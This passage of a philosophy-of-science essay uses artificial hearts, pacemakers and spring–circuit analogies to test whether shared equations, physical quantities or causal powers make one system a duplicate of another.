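Grain applies to time as well as size, so whether we would say that two artificial hearts do the same thing can depend on the interval over which we measure their flow. A SynCardia and a BiVACOR can both move 6 liters of blood in a minute. Measurements every tenth of a second would show the SynCardia delivering blood in bursts, as a natural heart does, while the BiVACOR's flow is nearly steady unless its controller varies the pump's speed.

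### What decides the grain

On one view, how well an artificial heart duplicates a natural one depends on why we are comparing them. A surgeon whose patient will die within the hour needs to know how many liters per minute the device pumps. A company testing whether a new drug poisons heart muscle needs the right cells, so for that purpose the printed heart is a better duplicate than either pump. Brinz takes the same approach to forest fires.

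But if a patient's kidneys depend on BNP, the patient will suffer from its absence even if the surgeon cared only about flow. This suggests that which of the heart's powers matter depends on the rest of the body. We could count a difference between the artificial heart and the original as relevant if it changes something elsewhere in the body. By this test, the pulse matters if blood vessels respond to it, and the color of the pump probably doesn't matter.

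Judging a replacement heart by its effects on the body is more objective than judging it by anyone's purposes, but it counts too many differences. The immune system attacks a donor heart because of proteins on the surface of its cells. About half of transplant recipients die within ten years, often because their drugs suppress the immune system too much or too little. Titanium has no such proteins, so in this respect a metal pump suits the body better than a human heart does. The proteins affect the patient, but they have nothing to do with what makes a heart a good pump. Observing the body can therefore show which differences have effects, but not which effects are part of a heart's work. Doctors can at least check the kidneys after an operation, whereas there is no agreed way to check which level of detail matters for a mind.

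Biological function offers a way to narrow the list. Philosophers such as Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander hold that an organ's function is whatever its ancestors did that helped natural selection preserve it. Hearts pump blood and also make a thumping sound, but animals with hearts survived because of the pumping, so pumping is the heart's function, even though the sound is useful to doctors. On this view, a heart gets its function from its ancestry, so it keeps that function even when it can no longer pump. This is why a failed heart still counts as a heart and why we can say something has gone wrong with it.

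On this view, a heart probably has several functions. The release of BNP helps to control blood pressure, and natural selection could easily have favored that too. The pulse is harder to classify. Muscle can push blood only by contracting and relaxing, so the pulse may have begun as a side effect of the heart being made of muscle. William Cohn, a surgeon who works on the BiVACOR, compares it to the flapping of wings, which airplanes do without. But arteries have evolved with a pulse for hundreds of millions of years, and they may now need it even if producing it isn't a function of the heart.

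Duplication also can't require a particular history. An artificial heart has no ancestors that natural selection favored, and any function it has comes from its designers. A heart formed by chance, like the copy of a person in the philosopher Donald Davidson's swamp thought experiment, could keep a patient alive even though it had neither an evolved nor a designed function. The history of natural hearts can help us choose what to reproduce, but whether a device reproduces it depends on what the device does now.

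Searle would not have accepted function as an objective way to choose which powers count. He thought that hearts pump blood whether or not anyone observes them, but that calling this their function adds a human judgment that survival is good and heart disease is bad. Millikan would answer that the history of natural selection is a fact like any other. If Searle is right, it is an objective fact that an artificial heart pumps, but pumping is the power that counts partly because we chose it. His distinction between simulation and duplication still applies to the computer model, which moves no blood however we describe it. The distinction is less clear when we ask whether the SynCardia duplicates a heart or only one of the things a heart does.

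### Pressure, flow and volume

The two devices easily meet the physical-quantities criterion, because blood pressure and flow vary in them as in a natural heart. The computer model fails it because its pressures are stored numbers. The criterion covers hormones only if we include the concentration of BNP in the list of quantities, so it has its own version of the problem of grain.

The governing-equations criterion gives different results depending on which equation we choose. For the body's circulation as a whole, a common approximation is:

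P_arteries − P_veins = Q × R

Here P is pressure, Q is the flow in liters per minute, and R is the resistance of the blood vessels. With a flow of 5 and a resistance of 18, the pressure difference is 90 millimeters of mercury. The equation holds for patients with either device, but this is an easy test for an artificial heart to pass. The equation would hold with any other steady source of flow, because the resistance is a property of the vessels, not the pump.

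Physiologists often describe a natural ventricle with another equation:

P(t) = E(t) × (V(t) − V₀)

The pressure in a ventricle can be modeled as P = E(V − V₀), where V is the volume of blood in the ventricle, V₀ is the volume at which the blood exerts no pressure, and E is the stiffness of the wall, which rises and falls with every beat. Suppose V₀ is 10 milliliters. When the ventricle is relaxed and holds 120 milliliters, with a stiffness of 0.1 mmHg per milliliter, the pressure is 11 mmHg. When it has squeezed down to 50 milliliters and its stiffness has risen to 2.5 mmHg per milliliter, the pressure is 100 mmHg.

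Neither device obeys this equation. In the SynCardia, the pressure on the blood comes mainly from the air behind the membrane, not from a wall that stiffens. In the BiVACOR, the volume of blood inside the housing hardly changes. An equation relating flow to filling pressure would be a fairer test, since higher inlet pressure produces more flow in both the natural heart and the BiVACOR. But the exact curves differ, so here too the devices pass only if we allow a margin of error.

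The causal-powers criterion comes closest to the way doctors and patients talk about artificial hearts, provided that the relevant power is circulating blood without destroying it. Both devices then count as duplicates at the level of the organ, but not at the level of hormones and nerves or of cells. If a duplicate must instead follow the same equation as the ventricle, neither device duplicates a heart's pumping, even in a patient who has no other heart.

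## Pacemakers

An artificial heart pumps blood, but a natural heart also times its own beats. Each beat starts in the sinoatrial node, a small patch of cells in the wall of the right atrium. Researchers have reproduced the node's work in several very different ways. One circuit followed an equation for the heart's rhythm but never drove a heart, while the pacemakers that doctors implant drive hearts every day without working the way the node does. Pacing is therefore a better test than pumping of whether the devices that share the heart's equations are also the ones that share its effects.

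### The heart's own rhythm

The node has only about 10,000 pacemaker cells (Grijalva, Gu and colleagues, 2019, *Engineered Cardiac Pacemaker Nodes Created by TBX18 Gene Transfer Overcome Source–Sink Mismatch*), yet each of its signals makes billions of muscle cells contract. Both kinds of cell, like neurons, have a membrane potential and ion channels. A working muscle cell stays at a steady negative voltage between beats until current from a neighbor or an electrode excites it. A pacemaker cell's voltage, as *Pacemaking in the heart* explains, starts to drift upward as soon as one spike ends and continues until it triggers the next.

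*Speeding Up the Heart?* describes the sequence of currents that produces the drift. When the voltage is at its lowest, positive ions flow in through HCN channels. Physiologists call this the funny current because HCN channels open when the cell becomes more negative, while most voltage-gated channels open when it becomes less negative. The rising voltage then opens two kinds of calcium channel, and sodium channels add to the current late in the drift. The cell fires at about −40 millivolts, the threshold given in *The Cardiac Pacemaker Story*. Potassium then flows out, the voltage falls, and the cycle starts again.

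In a second mechanism, described in *iPSC-Derived Biological Pacemaker*, a store inside the cell releases calcium in a regular rhythm. A protein in the membrane expels each calcium ion in exchange for three sodium ions. Calcium carries two positive charges and sodium one, so each exchange adds one positive charge to the cell and brings it closer to firing. A pump then refills the store. Physiologists argued for decades about which mechanism sets the rhythm. *The Cardiac Pacemaker Story* describes the field as having settled on a combination of the two, but *Pacemaking in the heart*, a 2026 review, still calls the question highly contested. So nobody has a final set of equations for the node that a reproduction would have to obey to meet the governing-equations criterion.

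Nerves and hormones change the heart rate partly by changing the slope of the drift. Suppose a cell starts at −60 millivolts and drifts upward at 40 millivolts per second, reaching −40 after half a second. If the spike and recovery take another 0.3 seconds, the heart beats 75 times a minute. If adrenaline doubles the slope, the drift takes a quarter of a second and the rate rises to about 109.

### An electrical heart from 1928

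In 1926 the Dutch physicist Balthasar van der Pol published an equation for systems that keep oscillating by themselves:

x″ − ε(1 − x²)x′ + x = 0

Here x is the quantity that oscillates, such as a voltage, x′ is its rate of change, and x″ is the rate at which x′ changes. Without the middle term, x would swing forever, like a weight on a frictionless spring. The middle term adds energy when x is between −1 and 1 and removes it outside that range. Small swings therefore grow and large ones shrink, until x swings between about 2 and −2 whatever its starting point.

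The constant ε determines the shape of the swing. When ε is close to zero, x traces a smooth wave with a period of about 6.3 units of time. When ε is 10, x falls slowly from 2 toward 1, jumps to −2, rises slowly toward −1 and jumps back to 2, with a period of about 19. Van der Pol called this a relaxation oscillation, after the discharge of a capacitor.

A battery, a resistor, a capacitor and a neon lamp can produce a regular beat. The battery slowly charges the capacitor through the resistor. The lamp doesn't conduct until the voltage across it is high enough to make the gas glow. It then drains the capacitor almost at once and goes out. With a 120-volt supply, a 1-million-ohm resistor, a 1.2-microfarad capacitor and a lamp that lights at 90 volts and goes out at 60, recharging takes 1.2 × ln 2 seconds, or about 0.83. The lamp therefore flashes about 72 times a minute, a typical rate for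 a resting heart.

Van der Pol and his colleague Jan van der Mark published an electrical model of the heart in 1928. It had three such oscillators, one each for the node, the atria and the ventricles. Each drove the next, with a delay before the ventricles because the signal in a real heart also pauses there. They chose this kind of oscillator because an outside signal easily changes its rate but hardly affects the size of its swings, and the same is true of a heartbeat.

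The model also reproduced some heart rhythm disorders. When its builders weakened the connection to the third oscillator, the "ventricles" missed some beats. When they cut the connection, the ventricles kept beating at their own slower rate, as they do in patients with complete heart block, whose ventricles no longer receive the signal from the atria. A stray pulse produced an extra beat. But the model was not attached to a heart and did not make any muscle contract.

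The equation fits the node only roughly. Replacing x with −x throughout leaves the equation unchanged, so x spends as long high as low. But a cell in the node spends much more of each cycle drifting than firing, and later researchers modified the equation to get a more lifelike rhythm. The equation doesn't describe the neon circuit exactly either, though it captures the slow build-up and the sudden release.

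This kind of equation also describes things other than hearts. *Van der Pol and the history of relaxation oscillations* (Ginoux and Letellier, 2014) recounts that the engineer Paul Janet had shown in 1919 that a single equation described a dynamo, a radio valve and an arc lamp that hums musical notes. If obeying this kind of equation were enough to duplicate the node, the arc lamp might duplicate it too.

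The Physiome Project's computer version of the model in *The Heartbeat Considered as a Relaxation Oscillation* splits the equation into dx/dt = y and dy/dt = ε(1 − x²)y − x. The computer stores x as a coded number, so on the strict reading only the circuit meets the governing-equations criterion, and only at the coarse level of detail where the equation holds.

### The implanted pacemaker

An ordinary pacemaker contains a battery, a timer and a circuit that sends pulses through an electrode touching the heart. Older models were bulky. In 1958, the radar technician Sid Yarrow built New Zealand's first, a large box that stood outside the patient (University of Auckland, *A pacemaker that could help the heart heal*, 2025). Some current models fit entirely inside the heart. *Abbott Pacemaker Receives FDA Approval* (Hodson, 2026) describes one that is 32.5 millimeters long and sits in the right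 ventricle without wires.

If a doctor sets the minimum rate to 60 beats a minute, the timer runs for one second after each beat. The electrode also picks up the heart's own electrical activity, usually a few thousandths of a volt. If a natural beat arrives within the second, the timer restarts and the device sends nothing. If none arrives, the device sends a pulse, commonly of 2 to 3 volts for about 0.4 milliseconds.

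The pacemaker's pulse changes the voltage across the membranes of the muscle cells next to the electrode. Their sodium channels open, the cells fire, and the excitation spreads from cell to cell. The node instead starts this spread by passing current directly from its cells into their neighbors through tiny pores. A spike in the node changes the voltage by less than a tenth of a volt and lasts well over a hundred times as long as the pacemaker's pulse.

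A pacemaker's timer typically counts the vibrations of a quartz crystal, 32,768 per second, and stores the count in binary. Nothing in it drifts toward a threshold as the voltage of the heart's sinoatrial node does. Many pacemakers also raise the heart rate when a sensor detects that the patient is moving or breathing faster. This matches another effect of the node and its nerves, but without adrenaline or a steeper voltage drift.

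### Pacemakers made from heart cells

Some biologists are trying to make a new node out of the patient's own heart muscle. Many of these experiments use TBX18, a gene that helps the node form in an embryo. *Pacemaking in cardiac tissue. From IK2 to a coupled‐clock system* summarizes early work on rat cells and on the hearts of living guinea pigs. Within days of receiving the gene, ordinary muscle cells from the ventricles began to resemble node cells. The potassium current that normally holds their voltage steady fell by 78 percent, a funny current drove the upward drift, and the calcium mechanism also started working. The changes persisted after the added gene was no longer active.

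A larger experiment, *Transient pacing in pigs with complete heart block via myocardial injection*, used eight pigs whose ventricles no longer received signals from the node. The researchers injected mRNA for TBX18 into the wall between the ventricles of six pigs. Cells use mRNA as instructions for making a protein and soon break the mRNA down. The other two pigs received mRNA for a fluorescent protein that should have had no effect on rhythm. All eight also received a drug for seven days to limit scarring, and the researchers recorded their heartbeats for 28 days. They concluded that TBX18 temporarily gave the hearts a pacemaker that could adjust its rate to the body's needs. Because there were only two control animals, the experiment provides stronger evidence that the method works than of how well it works.

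Biologists have also built pacemakers outside the body. Grijalva and colleagues used TBX18 to make pacemaker cells and assembled them into small nodes to study how so few cells can excite so much muscle. The muscle's steady negative voltage pulls down the voltage of any pacemaker cell attached to it, so a cell that fires well on its own may not do so in a heart.

More recent evidence casts doubt on TBX18 as a lasting treatment. In *AAV-mediated long-term TBX18 expression causes cardiac fibrosis* (2026), researchers used a virus to keep the gene active in mouse hearts, which became severely scarred. At doses low enough to avoid scarring, the cells lost some features of ordinary muscle but never developed a funny current or a pacemaker's rhythm. In the same study, the gene for one of the HCN channels produced strong pacing in rats with complete heart block when the rats were given a drug that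 acts like adrenaline. Adding TBX18 did not improve the pacing.

TBX18 is supposed to turn muscle cells into node cells, with all of the node's currents, while the channel gene adds only one of those currents to cells that otherwise remain muscle. A heart might beat equally well with either gene, but only a successful TBX18 pacemaker would generate its rhythm the way the node does, whichever equations for the node turn out to be right.

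### Pacing in time with the breath

A healthy heart speeds up slightly when a person breathes in and slows down when they breathe out. Nerves from the brainstem produce this variation, which fades with age and largely disappears in heart failure. Ordinary pacemakers can't restore it, because even those that follow the breathing rate adjust only to an average over many breaths.

The physicist Alain Nogaret and the physiologist Julian Paton developed a device that can change heart rate within a single breath. *Utility of a Novel Biofeedback Device for Within-Breath Modulation of Heart Rate* (O'Callaghan, Chauhan and colleagues, 2016) describes its two analog circuits, whose voltages follow the Hodgkin–Huxley equations, which relate a nerve cell's voltage to the ions flowing through its channels. Each circuit inhibits the other, so they fire in turn. An electrode on the diaphragm, the main breathing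 muscle, excites the first circuit when the animal breathes in, and the second fires once the first stops inhibiting it.

The researchers tested the device on anesthetized rats in two ways. In four rats, it stimulated the vagus nerve, which slows the heart by acting on the node. This also made their breathing erratic because signals traveled up the nerve to the brain, so the researchers had to cut the nerve above the electrode. In four others, the device bypassed both the nerve and the node, sending pulses straight to the heart beside the right atrium. This version used only the first circuit, which fired faster during each breath in.

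Paton, Nogaret, the physiologist Rohit Ramchandra and others then tested direct pacing in sheep, as reported in *Reverse re-modelling chronic heart failure by reinstating heart rate variability* (Shanks, Abukar and colleagues, 2022). They injected tiny plastic beads into the heart's arteries, which blocked small vessels and weakened the muscle. A healthy sheep's left ventricle pumps out 70 to 80 percent of its blood with each beat, but in these sheep the figure fell to about 45 percent. For four weeks, six sheep received pacing that rose and fell by 12 beats per minute with each breath, six received steady pacing at the same average rate, and five received none.

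Breath-linked pacing raised the flow of blood by 1.4 liters per minute, or 20 percent, compared with steady pacing. About half of the gap came from a decline in the steadily paced group, whose average flow fell from 8.7 to 7.5 liters over four weeks, while the other group's rose from 7.6 to 8.9. The improvement took about five days to peak and a week to fade after the pacing stopped. The muscle cells had shrunk back toward normal size, and the fine tubes that carry electrical signals into them had partly regrown. These effects occurred even though the device achieved breath-linked pacing for only 42 percent of the day. The groups were small, and some of the tissue results come from three animals.

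Three other sheep received pacing that varied by the same 12 beats per minute, but out of step with their breathing. Their blood flow dropped by about 2 liters per minute. The researchers had to put down one sheep and stopped the experiment after a week. According to the paper's methods, the out-of-step pulses came from the same neuron circuit, with a regular artificial signal replacing the one from the diaphragm, but a caption attributes them to an ordinary stimulator. If the first account is right, a circuit that obeyed the same equations helped some animals and harmed others, depending on which signal the researchers connected to it.

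The team found a similar gain in a second group of sheep. Two weeks of breath-linked pacing raised blood flow by 1.65 liters per minute, while steady pacing produced no significant change (Shanks, Pachen and colleagues, 2025, *Reinstating respiratory heart rate variability improves hemodynamic responses during exercise*). The sheep also pumped more blood on a treadmill than before treatment, even though the researchers had switched the device off for the test, so the heart had probably changed. *Increased cardiac output and left ventricular contractility in pigs* (Riesenhuber, Spannbauer and colleagues, with Nogaret as a coauthor) also reports that pigs pumped more blood with breath-linked pacing than without it.

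None of this shows that the neuron equations matter, because the sheep experiments compared patterns of pulses, not ways of producing them. A programmed timer with a breathing sensor could in principle send the same pulses at the same moments, and the muscle would respond the same way. The neuron circuit may still be a good way to get the timing right, since it adapts within a single breath.

Elliot's *Ceryx Medical Initiates First-In-Human Study of the Cysoni™ RSA Pacemaker* (2024) reports that the first human trial began in November 2024, when a hospital in New Zealand enrolled its first patient. Paton and Nogaret founded Ceryx. CEDAR, the Welsh center that runs the trial, says in its *Clinical Investigation Plan* (2025) that doctors will enroll 54 patients with heart failure who are having bypass surgery and randomly assign them to breath-linked or steady pacing for several days. A sensor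 at the nostrils detects breathing, and a module uses this signal to adjust the timing of the pulses from a standard external pacemaker. Hydrix, which designed the module, says in *Pioneering Cardiac Pacemaker System* that the module contains a Ceryx chip. The trial mainly tests whether the device delivers the intended rhythm and whether it causes more irregular heartbeats. CEDAR's *RSA-PACE* lists the trial as recruiting, so it is too early to say whether patients benefit as the sheep did.

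### Equations without effects, and effects without equations

The table compares each device with the sinoatrial node.

| | Governing equations | Physical quantities | Causal powers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1928 circuit | roughly, for the rhythm as a whole | voltage and current, no ions | drove no heart |
| Implanted pacemaker | no, its timer counts in code | voltage and current in its pulses, no ions | triggers heartbeats |
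| TBX18 pacemaker, if it works | yes, if the cells gain the node's currents | voltage, current and ions | triggers heartbeats and responds to demand |
| Neuron-circuit pacemaker | no, it follows equations for nerve cells | voltage and current, no ions | triggers heartbeats in time with breathing |

Voltage varies in all four, so the physical-quantities criterion separates them only if we add ions to the list. Each of the other two criteria can be met without the other. The 1928 circuit follows an equation for the heart's rhythm but does not make a heart beat, while the implanted pacemaker makes hearts beat without following the node's equations.

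The neuron-circuit pacemaker complicates the comparison because its circuits copy a part of the body other than the sinoatrial node. CORDIS, the European Union's research database, describes a newer version as emulating circuits in the brainstem. By the governing-equations criterion, the device could at best duplicate some of the nerve cells that signal the node to speed up. But when its pulses go straight to the atrium, it also does the node's job without following the node's equations.

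One could object that the 1928 circuit needed only an amplifier and a wire to drive a heart. A node kept alive in a dish doesn't drive a heart either, but it is still a node. Some early implantable pacemakers kept time with a relaxation oscillator, in which a capacitor charged slowly and discharged suddenly. The causal-powers criterion therefore has to specify whether a device that could drive a heart once connected counts as able to drive one. If it does, the 1928 circuit comes close to passing, but so does a computer running van der Pol's equation, since its output could trigger a pulse generator.

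That result seems less strange for pacing than it would for weather. A storm model connected to sprinklers could wet a lawn at the right moments, but the model would supply only the timing, and the water would come from the sprinklers. In a pacemaker, the program likewise supplies the timing and the pulse generator supplies the pulse. But timing is most of what the node does, while it is only a minor part of what a storm does, so a program that controls a pulse generator has reproduced a large part of the node's work.

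The separation also has a limit in the other direction. Let φ stand for the fraction of a heartbeat's cycle that has passed, and T for the length of the cycle. At rest, both the node and the implanted pacemaker roughly follow this rule:

dφ/dt = 1/T, with φ returning to 0 when it reaches 1 or when an early beat arrives

An early beat from elsewhere in the heart usually resets the node, much as it resets the pacemaker's timer. The timer holds φ only as a coded count, so on the strict reading it still fails the criterion, while a steadily charging capacitor would pass. But the rule describes only when beats occur, so any device that gets the timing right will fit it. Devices with the same effects therefore share some mathematics, though the mathematics of how they produce their timing can differ completely.

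### Whether the implanted pacemaker duplicates the node

The implanted pacemaker doesn't duplicate how the node generates its rhythm. Under Brinz's definition, a duplicate would need the properties and causal processes in the model, and a model of the node's rhythm includes a membrane whose voltage drifts to a threshold as ions cross it. The pacemaker uses a quartz timer, which has no such membrane or drift.

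A pacemaker does not quite duplicate the node's output either. The node passes a small, long-lasting current into neighboring cells, while the pacemaker sends a short pulse of a few volts through metal. In both cases, muscle cells then fire and pass the excitation on. Relative to a model that includes only electrical stimulation and the heartbeats it triggers, the pacemaker duplicates the triggering of beats. It replaces the steps before the muscle fires but does not duplicate them.

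How closely a paced heartbeat matches a natural one depends on where the electrode is. A pulse in the right atrium starts a wave that can follow much the same route as one from the sinus node. A pulse in the right ventricle spreads through the muscle by a different route, so one side contracts before the other, and in some patients this weakens the heart over the years. Many people paced in the ventricle have a healthy sinus node whose signal no longer reaches the ventricles. If their device senses each beat in the atrium and then stimulates the ventricle, it replaces the broken connection while the node still sets the pace.

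## Electrical circuits that obey mechanical equations

Van der Pol's equation fits a heartbeat only roughly. A weight on a spring and a simple electrical circuit can both obey another equation almost exactly. They have very little else in common, so they are a good test of how much a shared equation counts toward duplication.

### One equation for a spring and a circuit

Suppose a mass m slides on a smooth track. A spring and a damper (a piston in oil) connect it to a wall. If x is the distance of the mass from its resting position, the spring pulls it back with a force of kx, where k is the spring's stiffness. The damper resists with a force of c dx/dt, which grows with the speed. According to Newton's second law, mass times acceleration equals the total force. If F is any outside push, then:

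m d²x/dt² + c dx/dt + kx = F

Now suppose a source of voltage V drives a current around a loop that contains an inductor (a coil of wire), a resistor and a capacitor. The coil opposes changes in the current, and the voltage across it is L times the rate at which the current changes. The voltage across the resistor is R times the current. The voltage across the capacitor is q/C, where q is the charge it holds. The current is dq/dt, and the three voltages add up to V:

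L d²q/dt² + R dq/dt + q/C = V

Let the mass be 1 kilogram, the damping 2 newton-seconds per meter and the stiffness 100 newtons per meter. For the circuit, let L be 1 henry, R 2 ohms and C 0.01 farads. The equations are then the same, number for number:

d²x/dt² + 2 dx/dt + 100x = F

d²q/dt² + 2 dq/dt + 100q = V

Without damping or a push, the first equation becomes d²x/dt² = −100x. The function cos(ωt) satisfies this if ω² is 100, because differentiating it twice multiplies it by −ω². The natural frequency is therefore √(k/m), or 10 radians per second, about 1.6 cycles per second. The circuit's natural frequency, 1/√(LC), is also 10 radians per second.

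The damping ratio is the actual damping divided by the smallest amount that would stop the mass from overshooting its resting position. That amount is 2√(km), or 20, so the ratio is 2/20, or 0.1. The corresponding resistance is 2√(L/C), or 20 ohms, so the circuit's ratio is 0.1 too.

If someone pulls the mass 10 centimeters to one side and lets go, its position in meters is approximately:

x = 0.1 e^(−t) (cos 9.95t + 0.1 sin 9.95t)

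Each cycle takes 0.63 seconds, and each swing is 53 percent as large as the one before, so the mass returns to 5.3 centimeters, then 2.8, then 1.5. If someone puts 0.1 coulombs of charge on the capacitor and closes the loop, the same formula gives the charge in coulombs. The stretched spring and the charged capacitor also store the same energy, half a joule at the start. One cycle later each has about 0.14 joules left, and the rest has become heat in the oil or the resistor.

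The mechanical system and the circuit affect their surroundings differently. The mass can knock over a glass, and the spring can hold up a shelf. The circuit can do neither, but its coil can swing a compass needle and its current can light a small bulb.

### Analog computers

In "Linear Systems and Review," a chapter of *The Feynman Lectures on Physics*, Richard Feynman compares the two equations and remarks that "every consequence is the same." Changing the letters in the solution to one equation gives the solution to the other. Feynman then explains how engineers can use this to avoid solving the equation at all.

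Feynman's example is a car on a bumpy road. A car has several masses and springs that affect one another, so its equations are hard to solve by hand. An engineer can build a circuit in which coils stand for the inertia of the wheels, capacitors for the springs and resistors for the shock absorbers. A generator supplies a changing voltage in place of the bumps, and the charge on one capacitor gives the movement of the left wheel. If the wheel bounces too much, the engineer turns a dial to try a different shock absorber. He points out that the circuit's equations are no easier to solve than the car's. The circuit is useful because it is easier to build, measure and adjust.

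The circuit can also run faster than the car. With a coil of 0.01 henries, a capacitor of one millionth of a farad and a resistor of 20 ohms, the damping ratio is still 0.1 but the natural frequency is 10,000 radians per second. The circuit then goes through ten seconds of driving in a hundredth of a second. The two equations now have different coefficients, and they match only if we measure time in units of each system's own cycle. The governing-equations criterion presumably has to allow this rescaling, as it did for the vortex in Ward's chamber, or it would exclude a copy only because it runs faster.

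Other analog computers have parts that correspond to the steps of a calculation. In the differential analyzer that Vannevar Bush and his colleagues built at MIT around 1930, the rotations of long steel shafts represented the variables. To add up a changing quantity over time, the machine used a small wheel resting on a turning disk. The wheel rolls faster the farther it is from the disk's center. Later machines did this with electronic amplifiers and capacitors. To reproduce the mass on the spring, an operator connects one such unit to turn acceleration into velocity and another to turn velocity into position. Wires feed both results back to the first unit's input, where they combine according to the equation to give the next acceleration.

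These machines obey the equation as strictly as the coil and capacitor do, since their shafts really turn or their voltages really change as it requires. But no single part of them behaves like a spring. Two devices can therefore follow the same equation without sharing what Chalmers calls a causal topology, the pattern in which their parts affect one another.

### Obeying an equation and computing its solution

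A digital computer can also predict the motion of the mass, but no physical quantity in the computer oscillates as the mass does. In the simplest method, the program calculates the acceleration from the current position and velocity, then assumes that the velocity and acceleration stay constant until the next step.

Suppose each step is a tenth of a second, and the mass starts at rest at 10 centimeters. The acceleration is −100 × 0.1, or −10 meters per second per second. The program gives these results:

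```
time (s)   position (m)   velocity (m/s)
0.0         0.10            0.0
0.1         0.10           -1.0
0.2         0.00           -1.8
0.3        -0.18           -1.44
```

After three steps, the computed mass is 18 centimeters past its resting position. A real mass would get only 7.3 centimeters past it before turning back. The computed swings keep growing, although friction should make them shrink. For this mass and this method, the swings grow whenever the steps are longer than a fiftieth of a second. Engineers know how to solve the problem by choosing shorter steps or a better method.

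This error can't occur in the circuit, because its swings could grow only if something supplied more energy, and a coil, a resistor and a capacitor supply none. The circuit can be inaccurate in other ways. If the resistor warms up and its resistance rises from 2 ohms to 2.1, the charge dies away slightly too fast, but it still obeys a differential equation, with 2.1 in place of 2. The program's numbers obey the rule for taking steps, which approximates the differential equation only when the steps are short enough.

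The strict reading of the governing-equations criterion has a basis in physics. The charge in the circuit follows the equation because of how coils, resistors and capacitors behave, and would do so even if nobody had ever written the equation down. The numbers stored in a computer follow it only because a programmer chose a rule that approximates it, and the same memory cells could hold the results of a different rule just as well.

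People also choose the parts of a circuit. The operator of an analog computer, much like a programmer, decides which equation it will obey by the way its units are connected. This makes the difference between analog and digital computers smaller than it first appears, but doesn't remove it. Once the operator has connected the units, a voltage rises and falls as the position of the mass would, while the digital computer still only has codes for the position.

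### Two circuits for one spring

So far the mass has corresponded to the coil and the spring to the capacitor. Engineers also use another scheme, which pairs them the other way around. It is easiest to see if we rewrite the mechanical equation in terms of the velocity u. The distance x is the total of the velocity over time, so:

m du/dt + cu + k∫u dt = F

Now connect a capacitor, a resistor and a coil side by side, so that all three have the same voltage v. The currents through them add up to the current I from the source:

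C dv/dt + v/R + (1/L)∫v dt = I

The equation is the same, but voltage now corresponds to velocity and current to force. To match the example, the circuit needs a capacitor of 1 farad, a resistor of half an ohm and a coil of 0.01 henries. Its natural frequency is 10 radians per second and its damping ratio is 0.1.

| Mechanical system | Force–voltage analogy: parts in series | Force–current analogy: parts in parallel |
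|---|---|---|
| Force | voltage | current |
| Velocity | current | voltage |
| Mass, 1 kg | coil, 1 henry | capacitor, 1 farad |
| Damping, 2 N s/m | resistor, 2 ohms | resistor, 0.5 ohms |
| Stiffness, 100 N/m | capacitor, 0.01 farads | coil, 0.01 henries |

The kinetic energy of the mass corresponds to energy in the coil's magnetic field in the series circuit, and to energy in the capacitor's electric field in the parallel circuit. Increasing the resistance increases damping in the series circuit and reduces it in the parallel one.

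The force–voltage analogy is the older of the two. The physicist Floyd Firestone proposed the other in 1933. LeCorbeiller and Yeung (1952) explain it by combining the older analogy with the fact that any simple circuit has a partner with the same mathematics, made by exchanging voltage with current and series connections with parallel ones.

Neither scheme is more correct than the other, but each has advantages. In *The inerter*, Smith prefers the force–current analogy for designing networks because parts connected in parallel in the machine are also in parallel in the circuit. A spring or a damper can connect any two moving objects, but a mass responds to its own acceleration relative to the ground, so in this analogy it corresponds only to a capacitor with one end grounded. A capacitor between two other points in a circuit had no standard mechanical counterpart.

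The inerter, introduced in 2001, fills the gap. The force with which it resists being squeezed or stretched is proportional to the difference in acceleration between its two ends. One version has a threaded rod that spins a flywheel as the ends move toward each other. If most of the flywheel's mass is about 25 millimeters from its axis and the thread advances 4 millimeters per turn, a 100-gram flywheel resists relative acceleration as strongly as a mass of about 154 kilograms would. Formula One teams used inerters in their cars' suspensions until the rules banned them starting with the 2022 season.

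The same uncertainty about what corresponds to what can arise within a single circuit. When nothing drives the series circuit, its charge obeys d²q/dt² + 2 dq/dt + 100q = 0. Differentiating each term shows that the current obeys this equation too, and so does the voltage across each part. The governing-equations criterion can therefore establish that something in the circuit changes as the position of the mass does, but not which electrical quantity corresponds to that position.

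### Formal and material analogies

In the 1960s, the philosopher Mary Hesse distinguished two kinds of relations in an analogy, which she set out as a table with one column for each system (*Analogy and Analogical Reasoning*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2013). Horizontal relations are the similarities and differences between matching items, such as the mass and the coil. Vertical relations connect items within a column, as when a force causes the mass to accelerate.

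In Hesse's terms, an analogy is formal if both systems fit the same formal theory, even if matching items have nothing else in common. A material analogy also includes similarities that people can recognize without the theory. For example, people noticed similarities between echoes and mirror reflections long before anyone had equations for waves.

The spring and the circuit have a formal analogy but almost no material one. A charge of 0.1 coulombs resembles a distance of 10 centimeters only in its place in the equation. Engineers can choose between two circuits because the mass has no obvious resemblance to the coil that would favor one pairing over the other. The matches on the chessboard, by contrast, have a material analogy with a forest, since both burn. A silicon neuron falls between these cases, because its voltage and current vary as they do in a nerve cell, but sodium and potassium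 ions don't carry the current.

Scholars disagree about how much an analogy needs beyond shared form. Gentner (2025), in *Analogy*, defines an analogy as the same system of relations holding among different elements, whether or not the elements are alike. By this definition, the spring and the circuit are an excellent analogy. *Models, Analogies, and Theories* argues against the view that any theory with an identical calculus will serve as an analogy, and concludes that similarity of form matters less than its supporters suppose.

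We could try to turn the formal analogy into duplication by choosing a more abstract target. If a model's variable stands for any quantity that swings around a resting value, the circuit has the required properties and duplicates a damped oscillation. Brinz accepts this kind of abstraction for logic gates. How much we learn about springs and circuits from it depends on whether "damped oscillator" names a natural kind or only a collection of things that happen to fit one equation.

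### The case for a natural kind

If damped oscillators are a natural kind, what we learn from some of them should hold for the others, and it largely does. If we push the mass back and forth with a force of 1 newton at its natural frequency, it swings about 5 centimeters each way. At twice that frequency, the same force moves it only a third of a centimeter. A radio uses the same effect to select a station. Signals from every station in town drive the electrons in its antenna, but the tuned circuit responds strongly only to frequencies near its natural frequency.

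Engineers have applied results from one kind of system to the other. In 1899, George Campbell used another researcher's work on strings loaded with weights to calculate how far apart to place the coils on a telephone line. Later, engineers more often applied electrical theory to mechanical systems. The engineer Warren Mason reported that it helped to raise the efficiency of ships' electric foghorns from less than 1 percent to 50 percent. Results about stability also apply to both kinds of system. If the equation's mass, damping and stiffness coefficients are positive, the free oscillations of any system that obeys it must die away.

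In *Bare Projectibilism and Natural Kinds*, Valero holds that how natural a kind is depends only on how well we can extend findings from some members to others. On this view, damped oscillators are a natural kind to a considerable degree.

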